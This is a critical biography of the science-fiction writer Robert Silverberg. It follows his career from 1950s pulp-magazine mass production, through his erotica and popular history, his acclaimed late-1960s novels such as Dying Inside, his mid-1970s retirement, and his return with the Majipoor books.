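# Robert Silverberg: a career in science fiction from the 1950s magazines to Grand Master

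## Columbia and a million words a year, 1949 to 1965

Robert Silverberg, born in New York City in 1935, is an American writer and editor of science fiction. He has published more than a hundred science-fiction books and won four Hugo Awards and five Nebula Awards. In 2004 his fellow writers named him a Grand Master, their honour for a lifetime's work. He started out writing adventure stories for cheap newsstand magazines, producing about a million words a year. In the late 1960s he became one of the most ambitious novelists in the field. He then gave up writing for more than four years, and came back in 1980 with a long, easygoing and very popular novel about a giant planet called Majipoor. He also wrote popular history, edited more than seventy anthologies and, from 1978, wrote a magazine column. Critics have argued about the worth of nearly every phase of his career, and Silverberg has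 joined the argument, sometimes criticising his own work.

Fandom is the organised community of science-fiction readers, who hold conventions and publish amateur magazines called fanzines. Members of the World Science Fiction Convention vote each year on the Hugo Awards, so the Hugos largely reflect readers' opinions. Professional writers vote on the Nebula Awards through SFWA (originally the Science Fiction Writers of America, later renamed to include fantasy). Silverberg was president of SFWA in 1967 and 1968.

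### How the magazines bought fiction

Before the 1950s, science fiction had almost no American book market and appeared mainly in magazines. The first were pulps, named, as Wolfe notes in *Historical Context*, for their cheap wood-pulp paper, and later ones were smaller digests. For years there were never more than eight or nine science fiction magazines in the country at once. Silverberg, in *Science Fiction in the Fifties*, puts the number at nearly forty by 1953, though some lasted only two or three issues. There were not enough competent writers to fill them. In his 1982 essay *The Fifties*, Malzberg, a younger science-fiction writer, calculates that thirty monthly magazines with eight stories an issue needed close to three thousand stories a year.

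In *Man in the Maze*, a long interview, Silverberg described the hierarchy of science fiction magazines to Latham (2020). Three demanding editors were at the top: John W. Campbell at *Astounding*, Horace Gold at *Galaxy* and Anthony Boucher at *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction*. Magazines such as *If*, *Infinity* and *Fantastic Universe* readily took stories that those three had narrowly rejected. Robert Lowndes, who edited several low-paying titles, was even easier to sell to, though he read everything carefully. *Amazing*, *Fantastic*, *Imagination* and *Imaginative Tales* each kept a stable of regular writers who delivered a monthly quota of stories. The editors bought these without reading them first, as long as the writers stuck to house policy, which was fast adventure, mostly for teenage boys.

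The top magazines paid three to five cents a word, the middle ones a cent and a half to two, and the bottom ones rarely less than a penny. Malzberg estimates that a family could get by on $5,000 a year and live comfortably on $12,000. He also estimates that a professional could earn $500 a month by writing about 28,000 words, allowing for rejected stories. Silverberg wrote nearly that much in a week once he reached his full pace.

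### From fanzine to Hugo

He came into this market through fandom. In 1949, at fourteen, he started a fanzine called *Spaceship*. At seventeen he wrote a scathing essay for another amateur magazine, *Fantastic Worlds*, attacking the teenage pulps he had enjoyed a few years earlier. Howard Browne, the editor of *Amazing*, sent in a gracious reply. Fantasy Literature's *In the Beginning*, a review of Silverberg's reprinted early stories, recounts that three years later he was writing for Browne and the magazines he had denounced.

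Silverberg studied at Columbia University, where he took his BA in 1956 (in English or comparative literature; accounts differ). Little of what he read there showed in the fiction he sold. He sold his first story, "The Sacred River", to a little magazine called *The Avalonian* in 1952, and "Gorgon Planet" appeared in the British magazine *Nebula* (unrelated to the Nebula Award) in February 1954. The next year the New York publisher Thomas Y. Crowell published *Revolt on Alpha C*, a novel for young readers. In 1956, at twenty-one, he won the Hugo for most promising new author, becoming the youngest person to have won a Hugo.

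It is a little unclear how much published work the voters had to judge. Lalumière (2004), in *A Brief History of Robert Silverberg*, mentions a handful of published stories and one novel. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Silverberg, Robert* gives a total of forty-nine science-fiction stories for 1956 alone. Presumably many of these came out too late to influence the vote, but "a handful" still looks low, since Silverberg wrote or co-wrote four of the six stories in the August 1956 issue of *Fantastic*.

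### The fiction factory

Silverberg owed part of this sudden abundance to Randall Garrett, an established science-fiction writer who knew the editors and introduced him to them. They became neighbours in the summer of 1955, when Silverberg, with a year of Columbia still to go, moved into the New York apartment next door to Garrett's. The two wrote together until 1957. In *Robert Silverberg*, an interview from 2000, Silverberg told Horwich that Garrett was good at plotting and had a scientific education but "couldn't stay sober long enough to get much work finished", while he himself had the discipline and a better grasp of character and style. This is only Silverberg's account, given more than forty years later. Some of their work was for the bottom of the market, but under the joint name Robert Randall they also sold Campbell, the most exacting buyer of all, the stories that became *The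 Shrouded Planet* (1957). The book describes, from the natives' point of view, an intervention by aliens who turn out to be human.

Pen names let one writer fill several slots in the same issue. Some, including Calvin M. Knox and David Osborne, were Silverberg's alone. Others were house names, which belonged to a magazine and were shared by several of its writers. Silverberg used two of these, Alexander Blade and S. M. Tenneshaw, both for his own stories and for collaborations with Garrett. Black Gate's *When Men Were Men and Aliens Were Green* points out that the April 1959 issue of *Super-Science Fiction* had two of his novelettes, "Vampires from Outer Space" as Richard F. Watson and "Mournful Monster" as Dan Malcolm. Later retitling and repackaging added to the confusion, and bibliographers have struggled with it ever since.

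Silverberg says in Boing Boing's *Remembering the golden age of pulps with Robert Silverberg* that he wrote from about 8:30 to noon and from one to three, Tuesday to Friday. He typed 20 to 30 pages each day, all of it first draft, which made a story of 5,000 to 7,500 words. If an editor wanted 3,000-word pieces, he usually wrote one before lunch and one after. At three he poured a rum or mixed a martini, put on a record and read, perhaps sketching the next day's story on a scrap of paper.

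On Mondays Silverberg took the subway downtown to deliver the previous week's work to editors, among them Campbell, Browne and Lowndes, and sometimes stopped at his agent's office for cheques. Most of what he delivered already had a buyer, because monthly arrangements fixed the wordage and the fee in advance. He occasionally offered a story to Campbell, Gold or Boucher, who guaranteed nothing. If they turned it down, he could nearly always sell it to a lesser magazine for a smaller fee.

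### Checking the million words

Silverberg puts his output in these years at a million words a year or more, and his routine supports that figure on paper. He worked four days a week at 5,000 to 7,500 words a day, which comes to 20,000 to 30,000 words a week, or between 1 and 1.5 million in fifty weeks. The slowest rate would have left almost no time for a holiday, and he did go to Europe in 1957, but at 6,500 words a day he would have passed a million in thirty-nine weeks. He wrote novels at least as fast, working five days a week at about thirty pages a day, and a typical novel for the paperback house Ace took him six or seven days. At 250 words a page (the rate his story figures imply), such a novel would be roughly 45,000 to 52,000 words long.

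This account is Silverberg's own recollection of his habits, and most later statements of the million-word figure probably go back to him. His published titles offer a rough independent check. Lalumière, relying on a website devoted to Silverberg's work, gives more than 220 short works and eleven novels for 1957 to 1959. Black Gate lists over 80 stories in 1958 alone. If each short work was about one day's typing and each novel about 50,000 words, he published roughly 1.65 to 2.2 million words in those three years, or 550,000 to 730,000 a year.

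That is well short of a million, but Silverberg was also selling mysteries, westerns and other fiction outside the field, and writing for men's magazines such as *Exotic Adventures*, which ran for six issues in 1958 and 1959. A million words a year seems believable for all his writing combined. Latham's figure of "close to a million words of SF annually" is probably high.

Silverberg was well paid. A million words would bring in $10,000 at the lowest rate of a penny a word, and $20,000 at two cents. He recalls that straight out of college he was earning about as much as Robert Heinlein and Isaac Asimov, two of the field's biggest names, and renting a five-room apartment on one of Manhattan's best streets.

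### Wasted talent or training?

In 1956 Silverberg attended the Milford conference, a gathering of science-fiction professionals. Latham writes that several older authors there upbraided him for wasting his talent, while Silverberg remembers affectionate teasing. The criticism he found most useful came from the writer Lester del Rey, who argued that a pulp story earned money only once. No editor would ever reprint it in an anthology or a collection, so however many Silverberg sold, he was building up nothing of lasting value. Silverberg says he took this to heart and began putting more effort into ambitious stories for the better magazines.

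The prediction held for nearly half a century. In 2004, most of the work from 1957 to 1959 had still never been reprinted. Silverberg told Latham in 2020 that neither he nor del Rey could have foreseen the internet, and that even the early pulp stories now get reprinted over and over and bring in income just as his stories for *Astounding* and *Galaxy* do. Some of that circulation can't be earning him much, since Project Gutenberg offers forty-one Silverberg titles for free.

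Subterranean, a small press, collected the pulp stories in expensive hardcovers after Silverberg had become a Grand Master, and there would probably be little demand for them if he had written nothing else. His later, better books seem to have created the interest in the early work, which is close to what del Rey was telling him. Silverberg more or less concedes this, saying that del Rey was fundamentally right for the time and that even a writer who cared mainly about money would have made more by aiming high.

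Silverberg has at times judged the quality of these stories more harshly than his critics have. In the 1970s he admitted that he had become hooked on the certain sale and had left his best abilities unused. He has also called the stories "utilitarian prose", produced in bulk. His judgment had softened by the time the reprints appeared. Silverberg (2005) warned readers of *In the Beginning* to expect little poetic vision and no deep insight into character, and described the stories as plain tales of action "written partly for fun and partly for money".

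Reviewers have mostly agreed with that description but differ over how enjoyable the stories are. Publishers Weekly found the first batch of reprints, *In the Beginning*, "deliciously slam-bang". It called most of the stories in a second batch, *Early Days*, formulaic and doubted that they would appeal to readers today. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls a group of the short novels "demonstrably competent, but just as demonstrably routine". It acknowledges that Silverberg handled the stock material of space opera (adventure on an interstellar scale) with a certain reserve, and it rates a few books above the rest, including *Master of Life and Death* (1957), about official measures to control overpopulation.

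Lalumière makes the best case for Silverberg's work of this period. He concedes that the novels, most of them for younger readers, may not have aged well, but argues that Silverberg was already among the most skilful short-story writers in the field. His main example is "Warm Man" (1957), a painful, often reprinted study of psychological isolation that anticipates the fiction of the following decade. If he is right about "Warm Man", Silverberg was already writing serious fiction alongside the piecework that paid the rent.

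It is harder to show that mass production taught Silverberg to write that way. He had sold to all three of the top editors by the age of twenty-one, so he could already meet a high standard. He attributes the improvement in his fiction from 1963 to having lived longer and to publishers loosening their rules. He certainly learned speed and reliability in the 1950s, but his other skills may have developed in spite of the quotas.

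### The collapse, and other trades

The magazine market collapsed in the same year that Silverberg published more than eighty stories. American News, the company that got most of the magazines onto newsstands, had to break itself up after a ruling that it was a monopoly. Malzberg counts twenty magazines that closed in 1958 and says the leading titles lost half their sales. Silverberg says the magazines had all somehow been profitable until the distributor failed. Malzberg thinks the market was already overextended, because the core readership had never been more than about half a million people, many of them children on allowances, and publishers were asking them to support forty magazines and three hundred books a year. The distributor's end explains why the collapse was so fast, but Malzberg's argument better explains why new magazines did not replace the ones that closed, as they had throughout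 the decade.

Early in 1958 two admired writers, Henry Kuttner and Cyril Kornbluth, died within a month of each other, both still young. Malzberg quotes Silverberg, then twenty-three, as having felt at once that they had "literally died from writing science fiction" and that he might be next. Among the magazine editors, Boucher resigned that year and Gold a year later, and Campbell was increasingly taken up with pseudo-scientific fads. Silverberg saw no artistic challenge and little money left in the magazines, and in 1959 he withdrew from science fiction.

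Silverberg's science-fiction books kept appearing, but most of those published from 1960 to 1966 were reworked from material he had written between 1957 and 1959. *The Seed of Earth*, for instance, began as a magazine story in 1957, appeared in a longer version in *Galaxy* in June 1962, and became a still longer book later that year.

His new work was of two very different kinds. One was popular nonfiction, much of it for younger readers, on archaeology, ancient history and exploration. *Treasures Beneath the Sea* (1960) and *Lost Cities and Vanished Civilizations* (1962) were early examples, and he had written about seventy such books by 1972. He told Horwich that archaeology was the only field outside science fiction in which he had not felt he was dabbling, because it was a journey into a mysterious past instead of an unknowable future. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction singles out *The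 Golden Dream* (1967) and *Mound-Builders of Ancient America* (1968) for careful research and writing, in contrast to his mostly mechanical early fiction.

The other kind was erotic paperbacks, usually under the name Don Elliott. William Hamling, who had bought Silverberg's monthly quotas for *Imagination* and *Imaginative Tales*, published the best-known line, Nightstand Books. In *Gang Girl/Sex Bum*, a review of a reprint of two of the novels, Reasoner (2011) says that Silverberg usually wrote them in six days each. *Gang Girl* (1959) follows a ruthless sixteen-year-old through the New York street gangs, and *Sex Bum* (1963) is closer to a hardboiled crime novel. Reasoner admired both, though he noticed occasional signs of haste, such as a character whose figure changes between chapters. Silverberg also wrote books of sexology as an invented doctor, L. T. Woodward, M.D.

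Nobody seems to know how many erotic novels Silverberg wrote. Latham says over 100, We Are Cult's *He Watched the Secret Sex Rites of Uganda* says over 150, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction estimates 200, some of them under pseudonyms he has never disclosed. His working speed doesn't rule out even the highest estimate. At six days each, 200 books would have taken 1,200 working days, or a little under five years of five-day weeks, which would have been possible between 1959 and 1965 even with the histories to write.

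Silverberg says, more or less, that he wrote these books to pay a mortgage. He told Horwich that at twenty-six he had bought a splendid house and owed a huge sum on it, which science fiction could not have paid off when $2,500 was a lot to earn from a novel that might take months. This can't be the whole explanation, because he turned twenty-six in 1961 and *Gang Girl*, his second book for Nightstand, dates from 1959. His own novels had not been taking him months, either. The debt may well explain why he wrote so many of the books and kept at it for so long, but the disappearance of the magazines is a likelier reason he started. He has never been embarrassed about the books. He made no secret of writing them at the time, called it "just a job", and thinks he did it very well.

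The reviewer Algis Budrys reported in *Galaxy* in December 1965 that Silverberg was writing and selling at least 50,000 words a week, about double the pace of his magazine days. Very little of this was new science fiction. For four or five years he wrote only an occasional short story in the field, when an editor pressed him for one. Then Frederik Pohl, who had taken over *Galaxy* from Gold, made him an offer that brought him back.

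## The novels of 1967 to 1976, and why he stopped

Pohl had been telling Silverberg for some time that he was writing below his ability. Silverberg replied that book publishers were buying everything he could write by prior arrangement, and he disliked the uncertainty of writing for magazines that might say no. Pohl had taken over *Galaxy* and its companion *If* in 1961, according to the SF Encyclopedia's *Galaxy Science Fiction*. To remove that uncertainty, he offered to buy any fiction Silverberg sent him, sight unseen, until he received a story he didn't want to publish.

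Like the monthly quotas of the 1950s, Pohl's offer guaranteed a sale, but it did not require Silverberg to follow a formula. A single bad story could end the arrangement. It led to "To See the Invisible Man" (1963), the linked stories that became *To Open the Sky* (1967), and "Hawksbill Station" (1967). Silverberg told Latham that he would not have written them without Pohl's offer.

Besides Pohl, he credits his age and the new freedom at paperback publishers such as Avon, Ballantine and Dell, which had begun to pay well for novels that broke with space opera. Age can't explain why the change began, since he was twenty-eight when "To See the Invisible Man" appeared. The paperback publishers probably mattered most for the novels, which changed later than the stories.

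In 1965 Budrys had been reporting Silverberg's output in words per week. In *Galaxy* for December 1968 he was surprised to find Silverberg writing "deeply detailed, highly educated, beautifully figured books" such as *Thorns* (1967) and *The Masks of Time* (1968). Budrys had some reason to be kind, as *Galaxy* was publishing Silverberg's fiction, but later critics have mostly agreed with him. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction also dates a new phase in his work from about 1967. It counts twenty-three novels and some sixty stories by the mid-1970s and, except for a few routine books, ranks them as the best work of his career.

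### Silverberg and the New Wave

The change coincided with the New Wave, a loose movement of the 1960s and 1970s that brought literary style, psychology and formal experiment into science fiction. British writers and editors led it, many of them connected with the London magazine *New Worlds*. Many older American writers and readers loathed it. Latham thinks Silverberg's fiction came to define the American side of the movement.

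Silverberg describes a looser connection to the New Wave. He was in London in 1965 while the group there was taking shape, and he spent a weekend at Milford in 1966, but he was never deeply involved in either place. He defended some of the New Wave writers against Lester del Rey, but agreed with del Rey's side that some of the new work was "arty garbage". He says he already knew from reading H. G. Wells and Aldous Huxley that science fiction could be serious. The movement gave him a market, because publishers became willing to allow experiments. He believes that most of what he wrote between 1968 and 1973 would have been unsaleable ten years earlier.

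The novelist Jonathan Lethem, in the Los Angeles Times' *Robert Silverberg, science fiction elder statesman* (2009), calls him "the youngest of the elders, and an elder to the New Wave". That seems about right, since most of the American New Wave writers were new to the field, while Silverberg had ten years of magazine work behind him and was president of SFWA when *Thorns* came out. He may not have been at the front of the movement, but he helped decide which new writing got into print as editor of *New Dimensions*, a series of anthologies of new stories, from 1971 to 1981. Hugo voters nominated him as best professional editor every year from 1974 to 1976.

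### Old ideas put to new uses

Silverberg told the Los Angeles Times that by the end of the 1960s he was tired of the genre's standard devices and wanted no more space battles or aliens. Yet he kept writing about aliens, time machines and robots, but used them in different ways.

In *Hawksbill Station*, which he expanded into a novel in 1968, an authoritarian American government uses time travel to exile its male political prisoners to the Cambrian period, roughly half a billion years ago. The trip is one-way, and the men live on food such as trilobite stew. Jim Barrett, once a revolutionary commander, leads a camp of middle-aged men, some of whom have broken down mentally. Then a young prisoner called Hahn arrives. He is vague about his past, and the others wonder if he is a spy.

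The prose is quite plain. Yon (2026), in *Classic Review*, finds no stylistic tricks in it and admires the book mainly for its account of how the regime took power and kept it. Barrett remembers failing to rouse the mass of contented citizens, who "feared rocking the boat more than they feared being devoured by the boat".

In *Downward to the Earth* (1970), a former colonial administrator returns to an alien world after its inhabitants have gained their freedom. Silverberg deliberately echoed *Heart of Darkness* (1899), Joseph Conrad's tale of a river journey into a brutal European colony in Africa, and he told Horwich that Conrad was one of his main influences from outside science fiction. Unlike Conrad's narrator, a newcomer who discovers what other men have done, Silverberg's administrator has his own part in the colony to answer for, and the novel becomes a story of repentance and rebirth.

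Silverberg twice combined artificial beings with religion. *Tower of Glass* (1970) follows the obsessive building of a new Tower of Babel while a race of androids struggles for emancipation. These androids are a subject people with a political claim, whereas earlier science fiction had often treated androids as a menace or a puzzle about who was really human. In the short story "Good News from the Vatican" (1971), the Catholic Church elects its first robot pope, where a 1950s magazine story might have made the robot a servant or a villain.

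*The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* suggests that nearly everything that happens in Silverberg's fiction of these years happens too late. This fits Barrett's exiles and the returning administrator well, and *Dying Inside* (1972) best.

### *Dying Inside*

In December 1969 Silverberg thought of the phrase "dying inside", and with it a story about a telepath who is losing his power. Most stories about telepathy are about someone who discovers the gift and learns to use it. Silverberg's telepath, David Selig, is a forty-one-year-old New Yorker who has read minds since childhood. He lives alone and makes a poor living writing term papers for Columbia students.

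Selig's telepathy has never done him much good, though Tom Nyquist, the only other telepath he meets, has grown rich from the same gift. When Selig's girlfriend Toni takes LSD, he enters her mind, the experience overwhelms him, and the relationship breaks down. Later he falls for Kitty, whose mind is closed to him, and he questions and tests her until she leaves. His sister Judith has resented his uncanny knowledge of her since they were children. By the end his telepathy is almost gone, and he and Judith are beginning to get on.

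Apart from the telepathy, everything in *Dying Inside* belongs to the New York of the time. Silverberg said that he had taken telepathy and "put it down in the kind of novel John Updike might write", though critics have more often compared the book to Philip Roth's work. Memories and essays interrupt the story, and the narration shifts between "I", "you" and "he". These shifts move the reader closer to Selig and further away as he loses the faculty that has defined him.

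Silverberg says the novel "wasn't the story of my life", but it can be read as his farewell to writing, since he stopped not long afterwards. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction treats the failing power as an analogue of the telepath's loss of creative joy, and Lethem calls the book "an intimate allegory of the artist's quandary". Silverberg's editor was worried enough by the manuscript to ask about his mental health, and Silverberg admits that he wasn't feeling all right.

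The dates partly support him. He proposed the book to Ballantine on the last day of 1969, when he was at his most productive, and completed three other novels before he began it in September 1971. He may have put his unhappiness into the writing, but he already had the central idea. The book took nine weeks to write, while he traveled back and forth between New York and California, compared with about a week for one of his 1950s paperbacks.

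Reviewers disagreed about the result. *Kirkus Reviews* found it slower and less tense than his other work, and the *Times Literary Supplement* thought it heavy and self-pitying. Richard E. Geis praised its observation, prose and maturity in his own amateur magazine. Others in the field disliked the introspection and the sex, or felt that the book was hardly science fiction. Much of the disagreement was about whether a science-fiction novel should spend so long inside one unhappy man's head.

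### Was this work neglected?

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls Silverberg's "relegation to the sidelines" a "continuing scandal" and blames a failure of criticism. His record of awards makes that hard to accept without qualification. For work from these years he won one Hugo and four of his five Nebulas:

| Work | Subject | Award |
|---|---|---|
| "Nightwings" (novella, 1968) | An ageing Earth and its conquest by aliens | Hugo |
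| "Passengers" (short story, 1968) | Invaders who take over human bodies for a time | Nebula |
| *A Time of Changes* (novel, 1971) | A society that treats selfhood as a sin | Nebula |
| "Good News from the Vatican" (short story, 1971) | The first robot pope | Nebula |
| "Born with the Dead" (novella, 1974) | The living and the scientifically revived dead | Nebula |

Only one of these is a novel, the only one of his from the period to win a major American award. According to *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*, several better novels, above all *Dying Inside*, went unrewarded, perhaps because voters found them too intense and uncompromising.

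Nine of the novels, from *Thorns* to *Shadrach in the Furnace* (1976), still reached the final ballot for the Hugo, the Nebula or both. *Dying Inside* and *The Book of Skulls* were nominated for both awards in the same year and lost both to Isaac Asimov's *The Gods Themselves*, though *Dying Inside* received a special prize for excellence in writing from the John W. Campbell Memorial Award. In April 1974 *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction* devoted a special issue to Silverberg, and a year later *Dying Inside* came nineteenth in a *Locus* poll on the best novels of all time.

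The complaint is stronger when applied to bookshops and general readers. *Dying Inside* was barely in print three years after publication. In 2009 the Los Angeles Times judged Silverberg the least known of the period's major writers, behind Ursula K. Le Guin, Philip K. Dick, J. G. Ballard and Thomas M. Disch. Lethem attributes this to the others each having a public persona, while Silverberg had only quality to offer. The variety of the work can't have helped, since a newcomer faces twenty-three novels with no obvious place to start, and even the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction has trouble naming a typical Silverberg story.

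Law (2026) enjoyed the Nebula-winning *A Time of Changes* as an adventure but thought it failed to deliver on its idea. The novel is set in a society where saying "I" is an obscenity. Its narrator, Kinnall Darival, a king's son, takes a drug that joins people's minds, and becomes a revolutionary and a fugitive. Law objects that the ban has so little effect on the society or the plot. The country is an ordinary autocracy with few civil rights, which could exist without any rule about pronouns, and the events of the plot follow from the drug rather than the ban.

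This seems a fair criticism of the politics, though the harm in the book is meant to be mostly private, because people forbidden to speak of themselves cannot easily be close to one another. If Law is right, the voters may have honoured the wrong novel, which is also roughly the view in the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction.

Yon liked *Hawksbill Station* better, finding it mature and uncomfortably relevant in 2026. But he objected that its women, when they appear at all, are mostly subservient to the men, and that Silverberg dwells on their looks. Silverberg recalled in 2000 that the sexual content of his fiction from about 1966 had seemed quite daring at the time. Some of it now looks dated. Yon also found Silverberg "smug" in the notes to his collected stories, but conceded that the impression may be unfair.

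### Why he stopped

Silverberg stopped writing in 1974 and announced his retirement in 1975. The exact date he stopped is slightly unclear. He told Horwich that he went back to work on 1 November 1978 after four and a half years, which would mean he stopped in about May 1974. In 2020 he put the break at "nearly five years", while the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says four.

Readers would hardly have noticed the break at first. *The Stochastic Man* came out in 1975 and *Shadrach in the Furnace*, the last novel he wrote before the break, in 1976. Locus notes that new collections of his stories appeared in most years of the later 1970s. He kept editing *New Dimensions* throughout.

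His explanations have varied. Around the time of his 1975 announcement, he blamed the book trade. Publishers let his novels go out of print after a few months, which he called "assassination". Major science-fiction editors had also told him that commercial publishing had no room for books like *Dying Inside* and the surreal *Son of Man* (1971).

By 2000 he was much less definite about why he had stopped. He told Horwich that after years of overwork he had not wanted to write any more. He couldn't say how much of this was due to fatigue, upheaval in the rest of his life, or readers' growing taste for "comic-booky stuff" like *Perry Rhodan*, a German series of space adventures.

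In 2020 he again gave the market as his first reason for stopping. He said the New Wave had collapsed, editors had narrowed their policies, and the success of *Star Trek* and Tolkien had brought in formulas he didn't want to follow. He added that he was in his forties by then (he was thirty-nine in 1974) and found writing "exhausting and unfulfilling". His later accounts also mention *Star Wars*, and in 2009 he said he thought it had killed the New Wave. But the film opened in 1977, so it can't have influenced his decision to stop.

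He had reason to complain about the market, but it was still buying his work. More than twenty of his stories and novellas appeared in 1973 and 1974, and magazines serialised the last two novels. A bad market also doesn't explain why he gave up writing altogether. When he could no longer rely on the magazines in the late 1950s, he turned at once to popular history and erotica and was soon writing faster than ever, but in 1974 he didn't turn to anything else. By then he could better afford to stop, since he had built up what he calls "economic freedom" over many years, but that wasn't his reason for stopping.

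Exhaustion is more convincing as the main cause. He had been a professional writer for twenty years, and he showed signs of strain well before the market turned against him. In 1971 he began working only in the mornings. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction lists no significant novel between *Dying Inside* in 1972 and *The Stochastic Man* in 1975.

His life had been unsettled too. A fire badly damaged his New York house in 1968, he had thyroid trouble, his marriage was in difficulty, and in 1972 he moved to California. He told Latham that his experiences in the "very liberated California" of those years were part of why he gave up writing. Disappointment over his best books must have made it harder to go on, and the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction suggests that the field's lukewarm response may have played a part.

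Silverberg has never accepted that this was writer's block, which he defines as wanting to write and being unable to. His return to writing supports his view, since he says he had no difficulty when he began *Lord Valentine's Castle* in November 1978 and worked on it for six months as though he had never been away.

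## The return to fiction, the novels with Asimov and the Grand Master title

Silverberg began writing *Lord Valentine's Castle* on 1 November 1978, apparently after he had already sold it. Six months earlier, the science-fiction trade magazine *Locus* had run a report by its editor, Charles N. Brown. Author Wars' *New Silverberg Novel* lists the report's full headline as "New Silverberg Novel: Record Advance Paid". The headline includes no figure, and the record was presumably for a science-fiction novel.

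Silverberg has given two reasons for returning to fiction. In 2000 he told Horwich that after four and a half years he felt he wanted to work again. Twenty years later he told Latham that the reason was "something as basic as financial need", because an expensive divorce threatened the independence he had built up. The dates fit the second account better, since he and his first wife separated in 1976 and he sold the book well before he started writing it. But he had been selling his work in advance since the 1950s, so he might have wanted a contract first in any case.

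The book Silverberg returned with was an odd choice for a man who had complained of Tolkien's influence. It is a long quest for a lost throne on an invented world.

### Majipoor

At the start of the novel, a young man called Valentine is sitting by a road above a city, with little idea of where he is going. A boy taking animals to market invites him along. The city is preparing for a visit from the Coronal, the planet's ruler. There Valentine shows a gift for juggling and joins a travelling troupe. On the road he learns that he is the true Coronal, and that an impostor has taken his throne and his body.

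Majipoor is much larger than Earth. Seven species of settlers share it with the native Shapeshifters, whom they have pushed aside. Speculiction's *Review of Lord Valentine's Castle* (2013) traces the idea to Jack Vance's *Big Planet* (1957), another adventure across a huge world, and Silverberg put Vance first when he listed his influences within science fiction for Horwich. For the juggling, Silverberg took advice from working jugglers, including the Flying Karamazov Brothers. LeDoux, who reviewed the novel for a jugglers' magazine (*Lord Valentine's Castle*, 1981), was pleased to find a major novel with a juggler for a hero and thought the descriptions surprisingly accurate about what goes on in a juggler's mind as well as in the hands.

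*The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction* serialised *Lord Valentine's Castle* from November 1979, and Harper and Row published it in 1980. It won the Locus Award for best fantasy novel and reached the Hugo ballot. Author Wars listings record it as a Science Fiction Book Club selection for June 1980 and put the British paperback in its thirteenth printing in 1995. Silverberg had earlier complained that novels went out of print quickly, but the 1995 printing shows that this one stayed in the shops for fifteen years, though not how many copies it sold.

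Silverberg told Horwich that he had intended to write only one Majipoor book, though he knew he had left the Shapeshifters' unrest unresolved. Lalumière calls the novel's last scene an awkward setup for a sequel. A year or two later Silverberg began writing stories about parts of the planet's history that the novel had no room for, and these became *Majipoor Chronicles* (1982). *Valentine Pontifex* (1983) then dealt with the unrest.

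Silverberg went back to Majipoor in the 1990s because the books were popular and because one of the *Chronicles* stories seemed to need fuller treatment. *The Mountains of Majipoor* came out in 1995. A second trilogy, set a thousand years before the first novel, followed: *Sorcerers of Majipoor* (1997), *Lord Prestimion* (1999) and *The King of Dreams* (2001). A last collection, *Tales of Majipoor* (2013), brought the series to eight volumes.

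### Long novels and short ones

*Graham Sleight's Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2010) treats *Lord Valentine's Castle* as Silverberg's next book to make a major impact after the burst of novels that ended in 1972. The main dispute about his later career is whether the book was also a decline in quality. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls it "luxuriantly expansive if at points rather leisurely" and describes almost everything he wrote in the 1980s as similarly relaxed. According to the encyclopedia, he toned down the psychological intensity of his earlier novels and aimed much of the work at what he saw as market demand. The books sold, but the full-length science fiction "sometimes seemed rather mechanical".

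Lalumière thinks Silverberg came back in 1980 as two different writers. One was the short-story writer of the 1960s and 1970s, still inventive and still writing about isolation. The other produced many enormous sagas, most of them without his full creative involvement. Lalumière complains that *Valentine Pontifex* reuses much of the plot and structure of the first book in its series.

Silverberg doesn't accept that he was merely serving the market. He told Latham that once he had dealt with the divorce, publishers offered him nearly as much freedom as in the New Wave years, along with "quite remarkable financial benefits". He named five works from this period as among his best, without mentioning Majipoor. Three are novellas published between 1985 and 1988: *Sailing to Byzantium*, *The Secret Sharer* and *We Are for the Dark*. The other two are novels, *The Face of the Waters* (1991), about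 human exiles on a watery world after the destruction of Earth, and *Hot Sky at Midnight* (1994).

The two critics disagree much less than they seem to, because both also admire the novellas. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction picks out the first two on Silverberg's own list. In *Sailing to Byzantium*, a man from twentieth-century New York lives among the idle immortals of a far future, who rebuild the great cities of history for their amusement and then pull them down. *The Secret Sharer* retells Joseph Conrad's story of a captain who hides a fugitive, but sets it on a starship, where the stowaway has no body and takes refuge in the captain's mind.

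Award voters also preferred Silverberg's shorter work. *Sailing to Byzantium* won the Nebula for best novella in 1986. "Gilgamesh in the Outback" won the Hugo for best novella in 1987. It sends the ancient Mesopotamian king to an afterlife where he meets Robert E. Howard, the creator of Conan. "Enter a Soldier. Later: Enter Another" won the 1990 Hugo for best novelette, the category just below the novella in length. In the story, computer simulations of the conquistador Pizarro and the philosopher Socrates talk to each other. *The Secret Sharer* was nominated for both the Hugo and the Nebula and won a Locus Award.

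Of the novels he published from 1980 on, only *Lord Valentine's Castle* reached the final ballot for either the Hugo or the Nebula. Nine had done so between 1967 and 1976. Awards are a rough measure, and the Gilgamesh story, with its pulp-magazine hero, may have had an advantage with convention voters. Still, a drop from nine to one is hard to attribute to luck.

Silverberg more or less explained the difference himself in March 2004, when he told Locus that the novella is the perfect form for science fiction. In eighty or ninety manuscript pages, he said, a writer can work out a complicated idea and show a culture and a character caught up in it, without the "exhausting and sometimes stultifying process" of stretching the story to book length. He added that publishers now expected very big novels, even trilogies. Although he had written two trilogies himself, he was talking about the field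 in general.

Both critics make exceptions for *Lord of Darkness* (1983), a historical novel set in Africa, and *Gilgamesh the King* (1984), which retells the Mesopotamian epic in the king's own voice. Lalumière calls the second a masterwork. Silverberg told Horwich that the story of Gilgamesh deals with death and the responsibilities of kings, subjects he had often wrestled with, and this may be why the book has the intensity that critics find lacking in the others. Lalumière also admires *Kingdoms of the Wall* (1992), but he thinks *The Face of the Waters* needs the concision of the earlier novels and doesn't quite achieve it.

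The charge of being "relaxed" best fits Majipoor and the big novels of the 1980s, and Silverberg has not defended those books much against it. It doesn't fit some of his 1990s books. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction itself describes *Hot Sky at Midnight* as bleakly pessimistic.

### Three novels from Asimov's stories

The three books that carry Isaac Asimov's name above Silverberg's look most like work done for the market. The idea came from Martin H. Greenberg, an anthologist who worked with both men. According to Holford's bibliography entry *Nightfall*, Greenberg suggested in 1988 that Asimov find a writer who would keep his most famous story essentially as it was and add a detailed beginning and ending.

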